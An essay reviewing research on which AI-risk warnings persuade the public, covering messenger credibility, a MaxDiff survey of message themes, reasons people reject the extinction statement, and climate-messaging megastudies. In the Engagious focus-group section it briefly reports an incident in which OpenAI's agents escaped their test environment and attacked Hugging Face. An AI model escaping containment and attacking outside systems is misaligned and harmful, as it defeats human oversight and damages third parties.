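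Separating expertise from motive matters for AI because developers have plenty of expertise, and critics mainly attack their motives. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) came closer to isolating motive in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*. A prosecutor or a convicted criminal argued for either more or less powerful courts. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. If the same pattern holds for AI, a company head who calls for limits on the company's own product should be persuasive, and one who plays down the risks should persuade few people.

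Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) offered an explanation for this in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*. People use a speaker's background and audience to predict what the speaker will say. If the prediction is right, they attribute the message to that background or audience. If the speaker says the opposite, they look for another cause, most likely that the speaker was convinced by the facts. In the experiment, a speech in favour of protecting the environment was more persuasive when readers had reason to expect a pro-business one.

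The same theory predicts that developer warnings will become less persuasive over time. In 2023 it was startling to hear the head of an AI company mention extinction. By late 2026 several had done so repeatedly, and people who expect such a warning don't need to assume that the facts prompted it.

The same experiments also imply the opposite prediction, that people will discount a developer's warning, if they think the warning serves the developer's interests. The criminal's interest was obvious, whereas a developer has interests on both sides. Strict rules could cost the company money, but critics see the warning as marketing or a bid for favourable rules. To people who agree with these critics, Amodei is arguing in his own interest, like the criminal who argues for weaker courts.

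An older result suggests that such suspicion might not matter much. In *An Experimental Comparison of Conclusion-Drawing by the Communicator and by the Audience*, Hovland and Mandell (1952) played students a talk in favour of devaluing the currency. Some heard that the speaker was a university economist, and others that he ran an importing firm and stood to profit. Students thought the businessman much less fair, but he changed their opinions nearly as much. The newer studies show a similar pattern, with labels affecting ratings of the messenger more than opinions on the subject. Of the classic experiments, this one comes closest to comparing a professor with a company head, although there had been no long public argument about the speaker's motives to influence the students.

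### What a warning is worth as evidence

Probability theory makes the disagreement more exact. How far a warning should move a careful reader depends on how much likelier the speaker is to give it if the danger is real than if it isn't:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real / chance of the warning if it is not)

Suppose someone starts with a 10% belief that a certain kind of AI system is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. The other figures in this example are also invented:

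| How the reader sees the messenger | Would warn if danger is real | Would warn if it is not | Ratio | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company head who loses money by warning | 30% | 3% | 10 | 53% |
| Professor with no stake | 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% |
| Company head who gains by warning | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 12% |

The two company heads could be the same person using the same words. The result is 53% or 12% depending on how likely the reader thinks this person was to give the warning even if there were no danger. How informative a warning is depends on how many times more likely the speaker is to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't, so a speaker who rarely warns is not necessarily more informative than one who often does. The professor in the example is the most likely of the three to warn of a real danger, but also warns fairly often when there is none.

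So "developers" may be too broad a category to have a single messenger effect. Signing the extinction statement did not commit a company head to anything, whereas Amodei's call for companies to slow down would, if taken up, restrain his own company as well as others. Karpf objects that Amodei's company was ahead and about to sell shares, which amounts to claiming that the restraint would hurt it less than it seems.

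Employees who leave can show more clearly that they made a sacrifice to give a warning. According to AIWI, an initiative that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares, 85% of his family's net worth, by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI. AIWI also records that after the press reported on the agreements, Altman announced that OpenAI would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. The risk was real when Kokotajlo took it, which is what matters for his credibility, but someone who hears only the end of the story may conclude that he gave up nothing. People may also suspect former staff of holding a grudge against their employer, a suspicion that scientists and company heads mostly escape.

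### How to tell the predictions apart

Researchers could start with the extinction statement, which both leading scientists and company heads signed. They could truthfully present the same sentence as the view of Hinton and Bengio to one group, as the view of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei to another, and without names to a third. If the company heads raised concern more than the scientists did, that would favour the against-interest prediction, and if they raised it less, that would favour discounting.

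Neither result would be conclusive, because the two groups of signers differ in more than their interests. Hinton and Bengio are Turing laureates, and more people have probably heard of Altman than of Bengio. An equal result would be even harder to interpret, because it could mean either that nobody noticed the names or that half the readers admired the company heads' candour while the other half dismissed it as marketing, and the two reactions cancelled out in the average.

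Varying the interest along with the messenger would deal with both problems. In a second experiment, a professor and a company head could each support a proposed rule in identical words. A random half of readers would learn that the rule would mainly cost the largest AI companies money, and the other half that it would mainly keep smaller competitors out. The rival accounts then make different predictions about the company head, relative to the professor:

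| What readers do | If the rule costs large companies | If the rule protects large companies |
|---|---|---|
| Credit people who speak against their interest | More persuasive | Less persuasive, or no different |
| Treat every developer warning as marketing | Less persuasive | Less persuasive |
| Suspect a bid for favourable rules | No different | Less persuasive, mainly on the rule itself |
| Attend to the content and ignore the messenger | No different | No different |

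The first account depends on the company head's advantage shrinking or reversing between the columns. Detecting such a difference between two differences takes about four times as many people as detecting a simple difference of the same size, so an experiment with a few hundred people per group would probably not detect the change, whichever account was right.

Researchers can further separate the two kinds of suspicion by choosing which outcomes to measure. People who see a warning as an advertisement should think the company's AI is more capable after hearing it, even if they don't think it is more dangerous. People who suspect a bid for favourable rules might accept that the danger is real but still oppose the rule. Asking only about general concern would miss both reactions. Researchers should also leave questions about the company head's motives until last, since asking them earlier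 may create the suspicion they want to measure.

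## Studies that ask people which warnings would move them

Campaigners often choose between warnings by asking people which ones they find most compelling. When the Seismic Foundation did this with AI warnings in October 2025, people found messages about jobs and children most compelling and messages about extinction least compelling. But people's opinions of a message are a poor guide to whether it will change their minds, and an extinction warning can rank last and still raise concern.

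### Eighteen messages on six themes

The foundation studies how to mobilise the public on AI. With partners at Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, it wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October through five online panel providers. Trippenbach and colleagues, who report the results, weighted the sample by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. They wrote three messages of similar length on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and for each one picked the most and the least compelling of four messages chosen at random from the 18.

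| Theme, from best to worst | Overall result | Where it did relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest score | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | Also high, with the least variation between messages | People aged 65 and over, women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters, the oldest respondents |
| Inequality and mental health | More often picked as least compelling | Ages 25–34 (inequality), ages 35–44 (mental health) |
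| Extinction | Lowest score | Ages 18–24, who ranked it fourth of six |

Trippenbach and colleagues state in their abstract that extinction was the lowest-performing theme across all demographics. In their detailed results it did slightly better, coming last or second to last in most groups but fourth among the youngest adults.

Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could greatly reduce its average. The mental health average would have been about zero, but a single line pulled it down sharply: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." The result for extinction also rests on three messages, and different ones might have done better. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the theme matters more than the tactic, though for jobs and children, plain statements of risk did better than storytelling or appeals to consensus.

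### How MaxDiff turns picks into scores

The method is called MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling. Suppose a respondent sees four messages, about jobs, children, weapons and extinction, and picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. Those two picks rank jobs first and extinction last, which settles five of the six possible comparisons and leaves only the order of children and weapons unknown.

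Now suppose 20 people answer the same question. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract its "least" picks from its "most" picks and divide by the number of times it appeared. With invented figures:

| Message | Times shown | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 20 | 10 | 2 | (10 − 2) / 20 = +0.40 |
| Children | 20 | 7 | 3 | (7 − 3) / 20 = +0.20 |
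| Weapons | 20 | 2 | 4 | (2 − 4) / 20 = −0.10 |
| Extinction | 20 | 1 | 11 | (1 − 11) / 20 = −0.50 |

In the Seismic test, each respondent saw 60 messages (four in each of 15 questions), so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3.3 times per person. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the sample, which is why a survey of this size can rank them fairly precisely.

When researchers ask for ratings, some people give every message 8 out of 10 and others give every message 4, and the researchers often end up with 18 similar averages. Forcing people to choose solves this problem, but the scores it produces are relative. In the example, the scores add up to zero, so unless all four messages tie, at least one must score below zero, even if all four are persuasive. If the researchers replaced the jobs and children messages with two weak ones, the extinction message would score higher even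 though nobody's opinion of it had improved.

A score near zero can mean that respondents ignored the message, or that half loved it and half hated it. Trippenbach and colleagues found the second pattern for the two remaining mental health messages, which people picked as best and worst almost equally often. The difference matters to a campaign that needs a few thousand committed volunteers more than mild approval from everyone.

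### Three explanations for the low rank of extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction warnings fail to mobilise people. The first is that, according to terror management theory, people reminded of death defend themselves by clinging to their existing worldview and dismissing the reminder. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development seems unrealistic to them. The third is that people engage more with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

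The test addresses only the third reason, and only loosely. It compared familiar harms with remote ones, but jobs and extinction also differ in how likely and severe they seem. A proper test would hold the harm constant and vary how personal the message is. The researchers did not measure whether respondents were avoiding thoughts of death or how well they understood exponential growth. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate in the case of AI.

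Some of the researchers' own findings fit their explanations badly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring mass death to mind, yet they did better than messages about inequality. In focus groups, people who discussed children repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots. This suggests that death does not always put people off, although terror management theory is mainly about people's own deaths. The jobs messages did especially well among people aged 65 and over, many of whom have retired, and people without children ranked the messages about children second. These respondents may have been thinking of relatives, or they may simply care about harm to other people.

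The focus groups also cast doubt on the top result. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can therefore rank first when people are asked what would make them act, even if they do not expect political action to solve the problem it describes.

### Reasons for rejecting the extinction statement

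Another way to find out why extinction warnings fail is to ask people who disagree with one. In an earlier survey by Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 extinction statement and 26% disagreed. To find out why, David Moss and his colleagues put the statement to a new sample of 1,101 Americans from Prolific and asked them to explain their answers, as described in Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. They then sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed. One explanation could count towards several themes:

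| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable enough, for example because it is not conscious | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common reason may stem largely from the statement's wording, which places AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many people objected to that comparison ("It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote). People who disagreed with the statement were not necessarily indifferent, since someone who thinks AI is less dangerous than nuclear war may still think it dangerous and want rules for it. Other people named climate change, which the statement does not mention.

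People who said that AI was not a threat yet often didn't explain why preparations could wait. One person remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had gone by. Another said they couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably. These comments date from 2023, and people who have since used far more capable systems might not repeat them.

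Younger people were more likely to say that other priorities mattered more (43.3%, compared with 27.8% of older people). But "older" here means above the median age of 30, and Rethink Priorities found the difference while exploring the data rather than testing a prediction.

Moss acknowledges a well-known weakness of explanations like these, which is that people often don't know why they hold an opinion and make up a sensible reason when asked. If terror management theory is right, a person who pushes away the thought of extinction would write that it won't happen or that there are more urgent problems, as many people did, rather than that they were avoiding thoughts of death. The study therefore can't rule out the avoidance explanation, although it offers simpler alternatives.

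Rethink Priorities also did not categorize the comments of people who agreed with the statement, some of whom may also have thought that climate change was more urgent. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether competing priorities lead people to reject the statement or are just common among respondents in general.

### From company heads to a real incident

If people reject extinction warnings because they find them implausible, a real incident should persuade them more than another warning from a famous person. Focus groups from the summer of 2026 weakly support this. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of sessions with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial while listening to a script to show how they reacted to each part.

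In the first round, in late July, Engagious used a script that gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found that fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the three company heads' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a sizable persuasive effect and that talk of catastrophe no longer seemed like fearmongering.

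This is rare evidence of how people react to developers' warnings, but it does not show that developers are bad messengers. Engagious changed the content along with the messenger, and professors might have failed to convince conservatives too. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by admitting that the risk sounds like science fiction. Engagious had no control group and does not say how many people took part.

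Engagious and Trippenbach and colleagues both recommend starting with familiar harms. Engagious moves on to catastrophe in the same message, once the audience is worried about jobs and children. Trippenbach and colleagues prefer to build a movement around familiar harms and hope that the resulting laws, such as mandatory testing and independent audits, will also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that such a movement might get no further than measures like age limits for chatbots. Participants in the Engagious sessions supported specific safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which suggests that campaigners can win support for some of these policies without mentioning extinction.

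### Judged and actual persuasiveness

All these studies rely on people's judgments of what persuades them. In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons of two messages in which researchers had measured both how persuasive people thought the messages were and how much they changed attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The message people judged more persuasive was the more effective one 58% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between how messages ranked in people's judgments and how they ranked in actual effect was −0.05, or practically zero.

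Other researchers had reached a more encouraging conclusion. In *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness* (2007), Dillard, Weber and Vail combined 40 results and found an average correlation of 0.41 between how persuasive people judged a message to be and how it affected them. They concluded that such judgments are useful for choosing messages. O'Keefe replied that this correlation compares people, while a campaigner needs to compare messages. An invented example shows how the two can diverge:

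| | Judged persuasiveness (three readers) | Average | Actual change (same readers) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 8, 6, 4 | 6 | 6, 4, 2 | 4 |
| Message B | 7, 5, 3 | 5 | 7, 5, 3 | 5 |

Among the six readers, judgment and change correlate at 0.83. But a campaigner who relied on the judgments would choose message A, even though message B changes people more.

O'Keefe suggests that these judgments may reveal more about the audience than about the message. Smokers who already plan to quit tend to rate anti-smoking adverts as more persuasive than committed smokers do. If the same is true of AI warnings, people picked the jobs messages because they were already worried about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues take a similar view, attributing the high score for jobs partly to inflation and the cost of living. The high rating for AI Impacts' text about music points to the same problem.

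MaxDiff shares this problem because it improves how researchers record judgments but not how well people predict their own reactions. However, people may be better at comparing messages about subjects as different as lost jobs and human extinction than at comparing two similar adverts, though nobody has checked this for AI warnings.

Researchers could test the warnings' effects without tracking what people do. According to *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021), which drew on 317 studies, the relative effectiveness of messages is strikingly similar whether researchers measure attitudes, intentions or behaviour. People exaggerate how likely they are to sign a petition, but the comparison between messages remains valid as long as they exaggerate about equally after each one. The main obstacle is cost. Detecting an effect of 0.12 SD takes 1,100 people per group,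 so an experiment with one group per theme and a control group would need 7,700 people, about seven times the Seismic sample. Comparing the themes with one another would take more.

### How the lowest-ranked message can still raise concern

Even if people could predict their reactions perfectly, a ranking would not show whether a message works. Suppose that four messages change concern about AI, on a 10-point scale, in one of two ways:

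| Message | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Children | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Weapons | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Extinction | +0.3 | −0.1 |

In the first case the extinction message raises concern, and in the second it backfires, but respondents who pick the messages that move them most and least will make the same choices in both. The statistical model that analysts often use for MaxDiff has the same property. It gives each message a strength u, and the chance that someone picks message i as the most compelling of the four on the screen is:

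e^(uᵢ) / (e^(u₁) + e^(u₂) + e^(u₃) + e^(u₄))

If four messages have strengths of 2, 1, 1 and 0, their chances of being picked are about 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%. Adding 5 to every strength multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction for each message's chance by the same number, so the chances stay the same. So even a very large number of picks can't show how strong the messages are compared with no message at all.

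The low rank of extinction in the Seismic test is therefore compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about extinction made readers think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ordinary polls also suggest that the gap between themes is smaller than the ranking implies. Trippenbach and colleagues note that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs.

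## What climate experiments found about messengers and frames

Researchers have tested messages about climate change for much longer than messages about AI, so climate experiments suggest how large an effect to expect from AI messages. A short climate message typically changes beliefs by about 0.1 SD or less and support for policy by even less, and it rarely gets people to do anything that takes much money or effort. The effect of the messenger ranged from small to substantial across experiments. It was largest when readers learned something revealing about the speaker, such as that he was arguing against his own party or did not follow his own advice.

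### How much a message changes

The best guide to typical effects is the megastudy, in which researchers test many messages on one large sample, with the same questions and a shared control group. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited climate messages on 13,544 Americans. The journal accepted their plan in August 2023 without knowing the results, so it could not favour striking ones.

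Six of the ten messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points (4 points is about 0.1 SD). None of the ten increased donations to environmental causes. According to ScienceUpFirst's summary of the same title, the most successful message combined the scientific consensus with inoculation, here a warning about the fake debates people use to cast doubt on that consensus.

An international test also found that behaviour that takes effort was hard to change. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 interventions that experts had proposed. They measured beliefs, support for policy, willingness to share information and performance on a tree-planting task that required effort. The study included more than 59,000 people in 63 countries, according to Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates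 different audiences* (2024). No intervention increased tree planting, and several reduced it. The effects also depended on what people already believed about climate change, which Vlasceanu and colleagues take as a sign that no single approach suits every audience.

Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy*, which tested 17 interventions on 31,324 Americans. The most consistently effective one emphasised that people can achieve something together and that taking part feels good. It increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points.

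Luck probably contributed only a little to the best of the 17 results. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 1,700 people, and chance would inflate the top result by only 2 or 3 points. The results more likely differ from those of the other two megastudies because Goldwert and colleagues chose interventions designed to produce advocacy, whereas Voelkel and colleagues chose messages because other researchers had cited them. Donating money and planting trees may also be harder to influence than advocacy.

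That matters for AI campaigners because focus groups in the Seismic project rarely connected the threat to jobs with politics. People worried by a warning may still need a reason to think that acting together would help.

### Telling people that scientists agree

Many climate experiments have tested the effect of telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed the gateway belief model to explain how this message could affect politics. In the model, the message first raises people's estimate of the share of scientists who agree. This makes them more convinced that climate change is real and human-made, and more worried about it, which in turn increases their support for public action.

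*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov and colleagues, 2024) measured the outcome at each of these steps. The study randomly assigned 10,527 people to read a control text, the 97% message, or an updated version which added that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis.

| Outcome | 97% message (SD) | Updated message (SD) |
|---|---|---|
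| Perceived agreement that climate change is human-caused | +0.47 | +0.47 |
| Perceived agreement that it is a crisis | – | +0.23 |
| Belief that climate change is real | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Belief that humans cause it | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Belief that it is a crisis | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| Worry | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Support for public action | +0.02 | +0.02 |

The message substantially changed what people thought scientists believed. It changed their own beliefs at most about a fifth as much, and had no detectable effect on their support for public action. An experimenter who measured only the first outcome would overestimate how persuasive the message was.

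The result for public action does not refute the gateway belief model, which predicts only a tiny effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that each SD of perceived agreement adds 0.2 SD to belief, and each SD of belief adds 0.3 SD to support for action. The message would then raise support by:

0.47 × 0.2 × 0.3 = about 0.03 SD

Researchers would need roughly 20,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the predicted effect. Većkalov and colleagues had about 3,500. Their 95% interval runs from −0.03 to +0.08 SD, which is consistent with the predicted effect but not with a large one.

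The sample may have made the effects look smaller than they would be in the general population. Većkalov and colleagues recruited through social media, and 68% of participants had a university degree. On average, participants already estimated that 85% of scientists agreed, so the message could raise their estimates by only about 12 points.

Older studies followed the same pattern. Većkalov and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many experiments. Consensus messages increased perceived agreement by 0.56 SD, and belief and worry by 0.09 to 0.12 SD. The meta-analysis by Jacob Rode and colleagues also covered other kinds of climate message and found no effect on support for public action.

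In a separate paper, Rode and colleagues (2021) call the evidence for the gateway belief model mixed. They note that support comes particularly from studies that question people before and after the message. This may be because such studies are more precise, or because of demand effects.

Researchers also disagree about whether consensus messages annoy the people who most need persuading. Rode and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment in which climate sceptics, particularly Republicans and independents, responded to such a message with reactance, a mixture of anger and counterargument. In the 27-country test, however, people who were on the political right or had little trust in climate scientists corrected their estimates of the consensus more than others, because they had started further from 97%. Among people who started with the same estimate, those on the left tended to move more.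 Some sceptics may therefore have resented the message and still learned from it.

### Agreement and disagreement about AI

Most people underestimate how much climate scientists agree, and the 97% message works by correcting that. An equivalent message about AI would raise concern only if experts were more worried than readers assumed, and they may not be when the risk is extinction. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put that risk at 5%, and many of AI Impacts' participants started with a higher estimate.

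The climate message reports that scientists agree something is happening, whereas the AI message reports a median probability of 5%, which can hide wide disagreement. A campaigner could truthfully write that at least half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 5% or more, and a critic could just as truthfully write that at least half put it at 5% or less. An experiment could randomly assign people to read one statement or the other to see how much the effect of expert opinion depends on the wording.

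Visible disagreement is likely to weaken the message further. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that even 88% agreement may have been too low to change anyone's mind about whether climate change is a crisis, and they cite earlier research in which small amounts of perceived dissent undermined consensus messages. Far fewer than 88% of AI researchers agree that extinction is likely. Political conflict could weaken the message even more. *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change* describes an experiment in which politicising the science undermined a consensus statement for nearly all partisans, Democrats as well as Republicans.

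Campaigners could instead be open about the disagreement. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, a plan for a forthcoming experiment, cites a study in which people rated scientists as more expert when the scientists presented both sides of an argument. That could help an AI researcher who admits that many colleagues think extinction unlikely. But people may respect the speaker more without becoming more concerned, and AI Impacts' participants tended to lower their estimates when they saw counterarguments.

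Another option is to tell people what other members of the public think. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair and colleagues (2025) write that people misjudge how much others care about climate change, which can produce a "climate of silence" in which people rarely discuss it. Većkalov and colleagues also cite evidence that people support public action more after learning that others consider climate change urgent than after learning that others believe it is real.

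A similar message about AI would not require experts to agree. It could report, for example, that 64% of Americans oppose building superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The message would work only if readers had assumed the figure was lower, so researchers should first ask them to guess it.

### Dire messages and new frames

Some psychologists think that frightening messages about climate change can backfire. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published the best-known evidence in 2011. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), a study designed to replicate theirs, describes the original result. Dire messages that offered solutions made people less sceptical about climate change, while those that offered none made them more sceptical. Both effects appeared only among people who strongly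 believed that the world is just. The proposed explanation is that an unpreventable catastrophe that strikes innocent people contradicts this belief, so they reject the warning to protect it.

If the same happens with AI, the one-sentence extinction statement could backfire with such people, because it calls the risk a priority without saying how to reduce it. Amodei's 2026 essays, which combine warnings with specific proposals, would be less likely to do so. The theory also differs from the terror management explanation that Trippenbach and colleagues gave for the low rank of extinction messages. Adding a remedy should help less if people reject a warning because it reminds them of death than if they reject it because the outcome seems unjust and unavoidable.

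The 2011 result alone is not a good basis for a campaign, because the pattern depends on both the message and the reader's personality, which makes it hard to establish without a very large sample. Other influential findings have also held up poorly. Before their megastudy, Voelkel and colleagues ran five replication studies of three highly cited climate strategies, with 3,216 people in total, and found limited evidence that the strategies persuaded people.

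Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test on AI. Researchers could give readers a detailed extinction warning and add, for a random half, a paragraph on how governments could prevent the catastrophe. They should also split the control group, with half reading the paragraph on governments without the warning. Otherwise a rise in support for regulation could come from the proposal itself, as with the politician's promise in Battiston and colleagues' experiment.

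Campaigners can change the frame of a message instead of how frightening it is, for example by justifying the same climate policy with the jobs it creates or the illnesses it prevents. In 2016, Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath concluded from their survey experiments that such simple reframing was unlikely to increase public support for climate policy.

Later megastudies offer more evidence that framing can help. In the advocacy megastudy, Goldwert and colleagues found that appeals to moral values such as purity and sanctity were among the most effective interventions and had positive effects even among Republicans. Voelkel and colleagues also got good results from a message about keeping American land pure. But they found that persuasiveness varied little between the parties, contrary to theories that predict large gains from targeting a message at a particular audience. A frame designed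 for conservatives may therefore work simply because it persuades people in both parties.

AI campaigners have been advised to start with jobs and children, but the climate results suggest that any single change of frame is likely to have only a modest effect. The comparison is loose, however, because climate researchers mostly gave people new reasons to support action on the same problem, while a campaigner who switches from extinction to lost jobs is warning about a different problem, which may call for different laws.

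### Speakers who break with their party

Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs tested whether people believe speakers who go against their own side. They showed 1,338 Americans an article in which the Republican senator James Inhofe dismissed climate science. One group read nothing else. The others also read a correction credited to scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians, with the same facts and quotation in each version.

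Benegal and Scruggs report in The Monkey Cage's *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018) that Republicans and independents were most likely to accept climate science when a Republican corrected Senator James Inhofe. The Republican's advantage was clearest on whether climate change is serious, where his correction did up to 15% better than the scientist's. Even Democrats responded better to a Republican than to a Democrat. Benegal and Scruggs suggest that Republicans are persuasive because they rarely take this position and may suffer for it. They mention Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who lost his primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change.

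The sample was too small to measure the advantage precisely. Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and only about a fifth called themselves Republicans. Perhaps 90 Republicans read each version, including independents who leaned towards the party. With groups of that size, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two speakers only if the difference is about 0.4 standard deviations or larger.

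The pilot, with 970 people, shows how uncertain such comparisons are. These are Republican readers' average answers on whether there is evidence for climate change, on a 10-point scale:

| What Republican readers saw after the denial | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.4 |
| Correction from Democrats | 6.5 |
| Correction from scientists | 7.2 |
| Correction from Republicans | 7.6 |

The Republican speakers outperformed the scientists by 0.4 points, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to +1.3. The wording also differed between speakers in the pilot, a problem Benegal and Scruggs fixed in the main experiment. The evidence that a Republican persuades Republicans better than a Democrat does is therefore stronger than the evidence that a Republican persuades them better than a scientist does.

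A later experiment, reported in *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021), did not find the advantage when correcting false beliefs about climate change, COVID-19 and vaccines. Corrections that cited a scientific consensus never did better than ordinary corrections, even when politicians from the reader's own party endorsed them. Readers found politicians from the opposing party less credible, and their endorsements may have backfired. For campaigners, avoiding endorsers from the opposing party might therefore matter more than finding one from the reader's own party.

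In a field experiment, Matthew Goldberg and colleagues ran a month of online adverts aimed at conservatives in two competitive congressional districts. The speakers in the videos included evangelicals and retired members of the military, according to *After an experimental online advertising campaign, Republicans shifted their views on climate change*, from The Journalist's Resource. The researchers surveyed 1,600 people in the districts before and after the campaign. *Tailored messaging increases understanding of climate change* (2021) reports that Republicans' understanding of the dangers of climate change rose by several percentage points.

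This is valuable evidence that a campaign can work amid everyday distractions. But it can't separate the speakers' effect from the text's, because the adverts combined sympathetic speakers with text written for conservatives. Goldberg and colleagues also caution, in a passage that The Journalist's Resource quotes, that changing basic beliefs about climate change does not always change behaviour or support for policy.

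The nearest AI equivalent of Inglis might be a politician who normally opposes regulation, or a conservative such as Steve Bannon, who signed the 2025 superintelligence statement. Such speakers might do better with conservatives than the company heads in Engagious' first script. But if people's views on AI depend less on party than their views on climate change do, the advantage would probably be smaller, because audiences would be less likely to think the speaker's side had a position to break with.

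### Advisers with large carbon footprints

Another set of experiments varied a climate scientist's own energy use. In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) asked 3,646 Americans to imagine a talk by a leading climate researcher. He told his audience to use less energy and recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more public transport. Someone then asked about his own energy use. In one version he had a modest house and efficient appliances. In the other he had a large house and a high energy bill, with no mention of plans to reduce it.

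People found him much more credible with the modest house, scoring him +0.51 on a scale from −1 to +1, compared with +0.07 with the large one. Attari, Krantz and Weber had found a similar gap in 2016, when the scores were +0.55 and 0.00. Participants in the newer experiment also said whether they supported the policy he had recommended. For five of the six policies, support was about 0.2 points higher on a 5-point scale when he had the modest house. The gap for renewable energy was only 0.07 points, perhaps because nearly everyone already supported it.

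Judging from the standard errors and group sizes, answers on policy had an SD of about 0.86 points. A gap of 0.2 points is therefore about 0.23 SD, a larger effect than most climate messages have. As in the experiments on AI-written messages and profit-seeking speakers, people changed their view of the speaker more than their view of the subject, but this time their view of the subject also changed noticeably.

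Part of the effect may come from the order of the story, because participants heard about the house at the end, just before they answered the policy question, when it was fresh in their minds. Because every version mentioned his energy use, the experiment can't show whether the large house lost him support, the modest one gained him some, or both.

Attari and colleagues also report that people who found the scientist more credible were more likely to say they would save energy at home. Their statistical model estimates that 32% of people who gave the lowest credibility score would say this, compared with 92% of those who gave the highest. These figures do not show that credibility caused the difference, because someone who cares about climate change is likely both to think well of a climate scientist and to plan to save energy.

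Speakers can regain credibility by changing their behavior. In a further experiment with 1,772 people, a scientist who had once flown constantly or wasted energy at home but had since changed was about as credible as one with a low footprint. Partial reform, such as installing efficient light bulbs and adjusting the thermostat, helped his credibility about as much as moving to a smaller house and installing solar panels.

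### Developers who build what they warn about

The head of an AI company who warns of catastrophe resembles the scientist who lives in a large house, since both add to a danger they ask others to take seriously. If the comparison holds, building AI should reduce developers' credibility a good deal and reduce support for the rules they recommend by less.

The scientist's large house reduced support for a carbon tax, even though the tax would have raised his own bills. He could have said that it isn't hypocritical to ask for a law that binds everyone while living as before until it passes. A developer could say the same about asking for a law that binds every company while continuing to compete. People may not accept this defence, or may not think of it unless someone makes it. Nobody has tested whether spelling it out helps.

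The comparison fails in several other respects, and they don't all point the same way:

- One house makes almost no difference to the climate, whereas a leading developer may contribute substantially to the danger it describes. That should make its inconsistency look worse.
- Living in a large house teaches a scientist nothing about the climate, but building AI gives developers knowledge that outsiders lack. Readers may trust them more for it.
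- The scientist does not profit when people believe him, so these experiments did not create the suspicion of self-interest that developers face.
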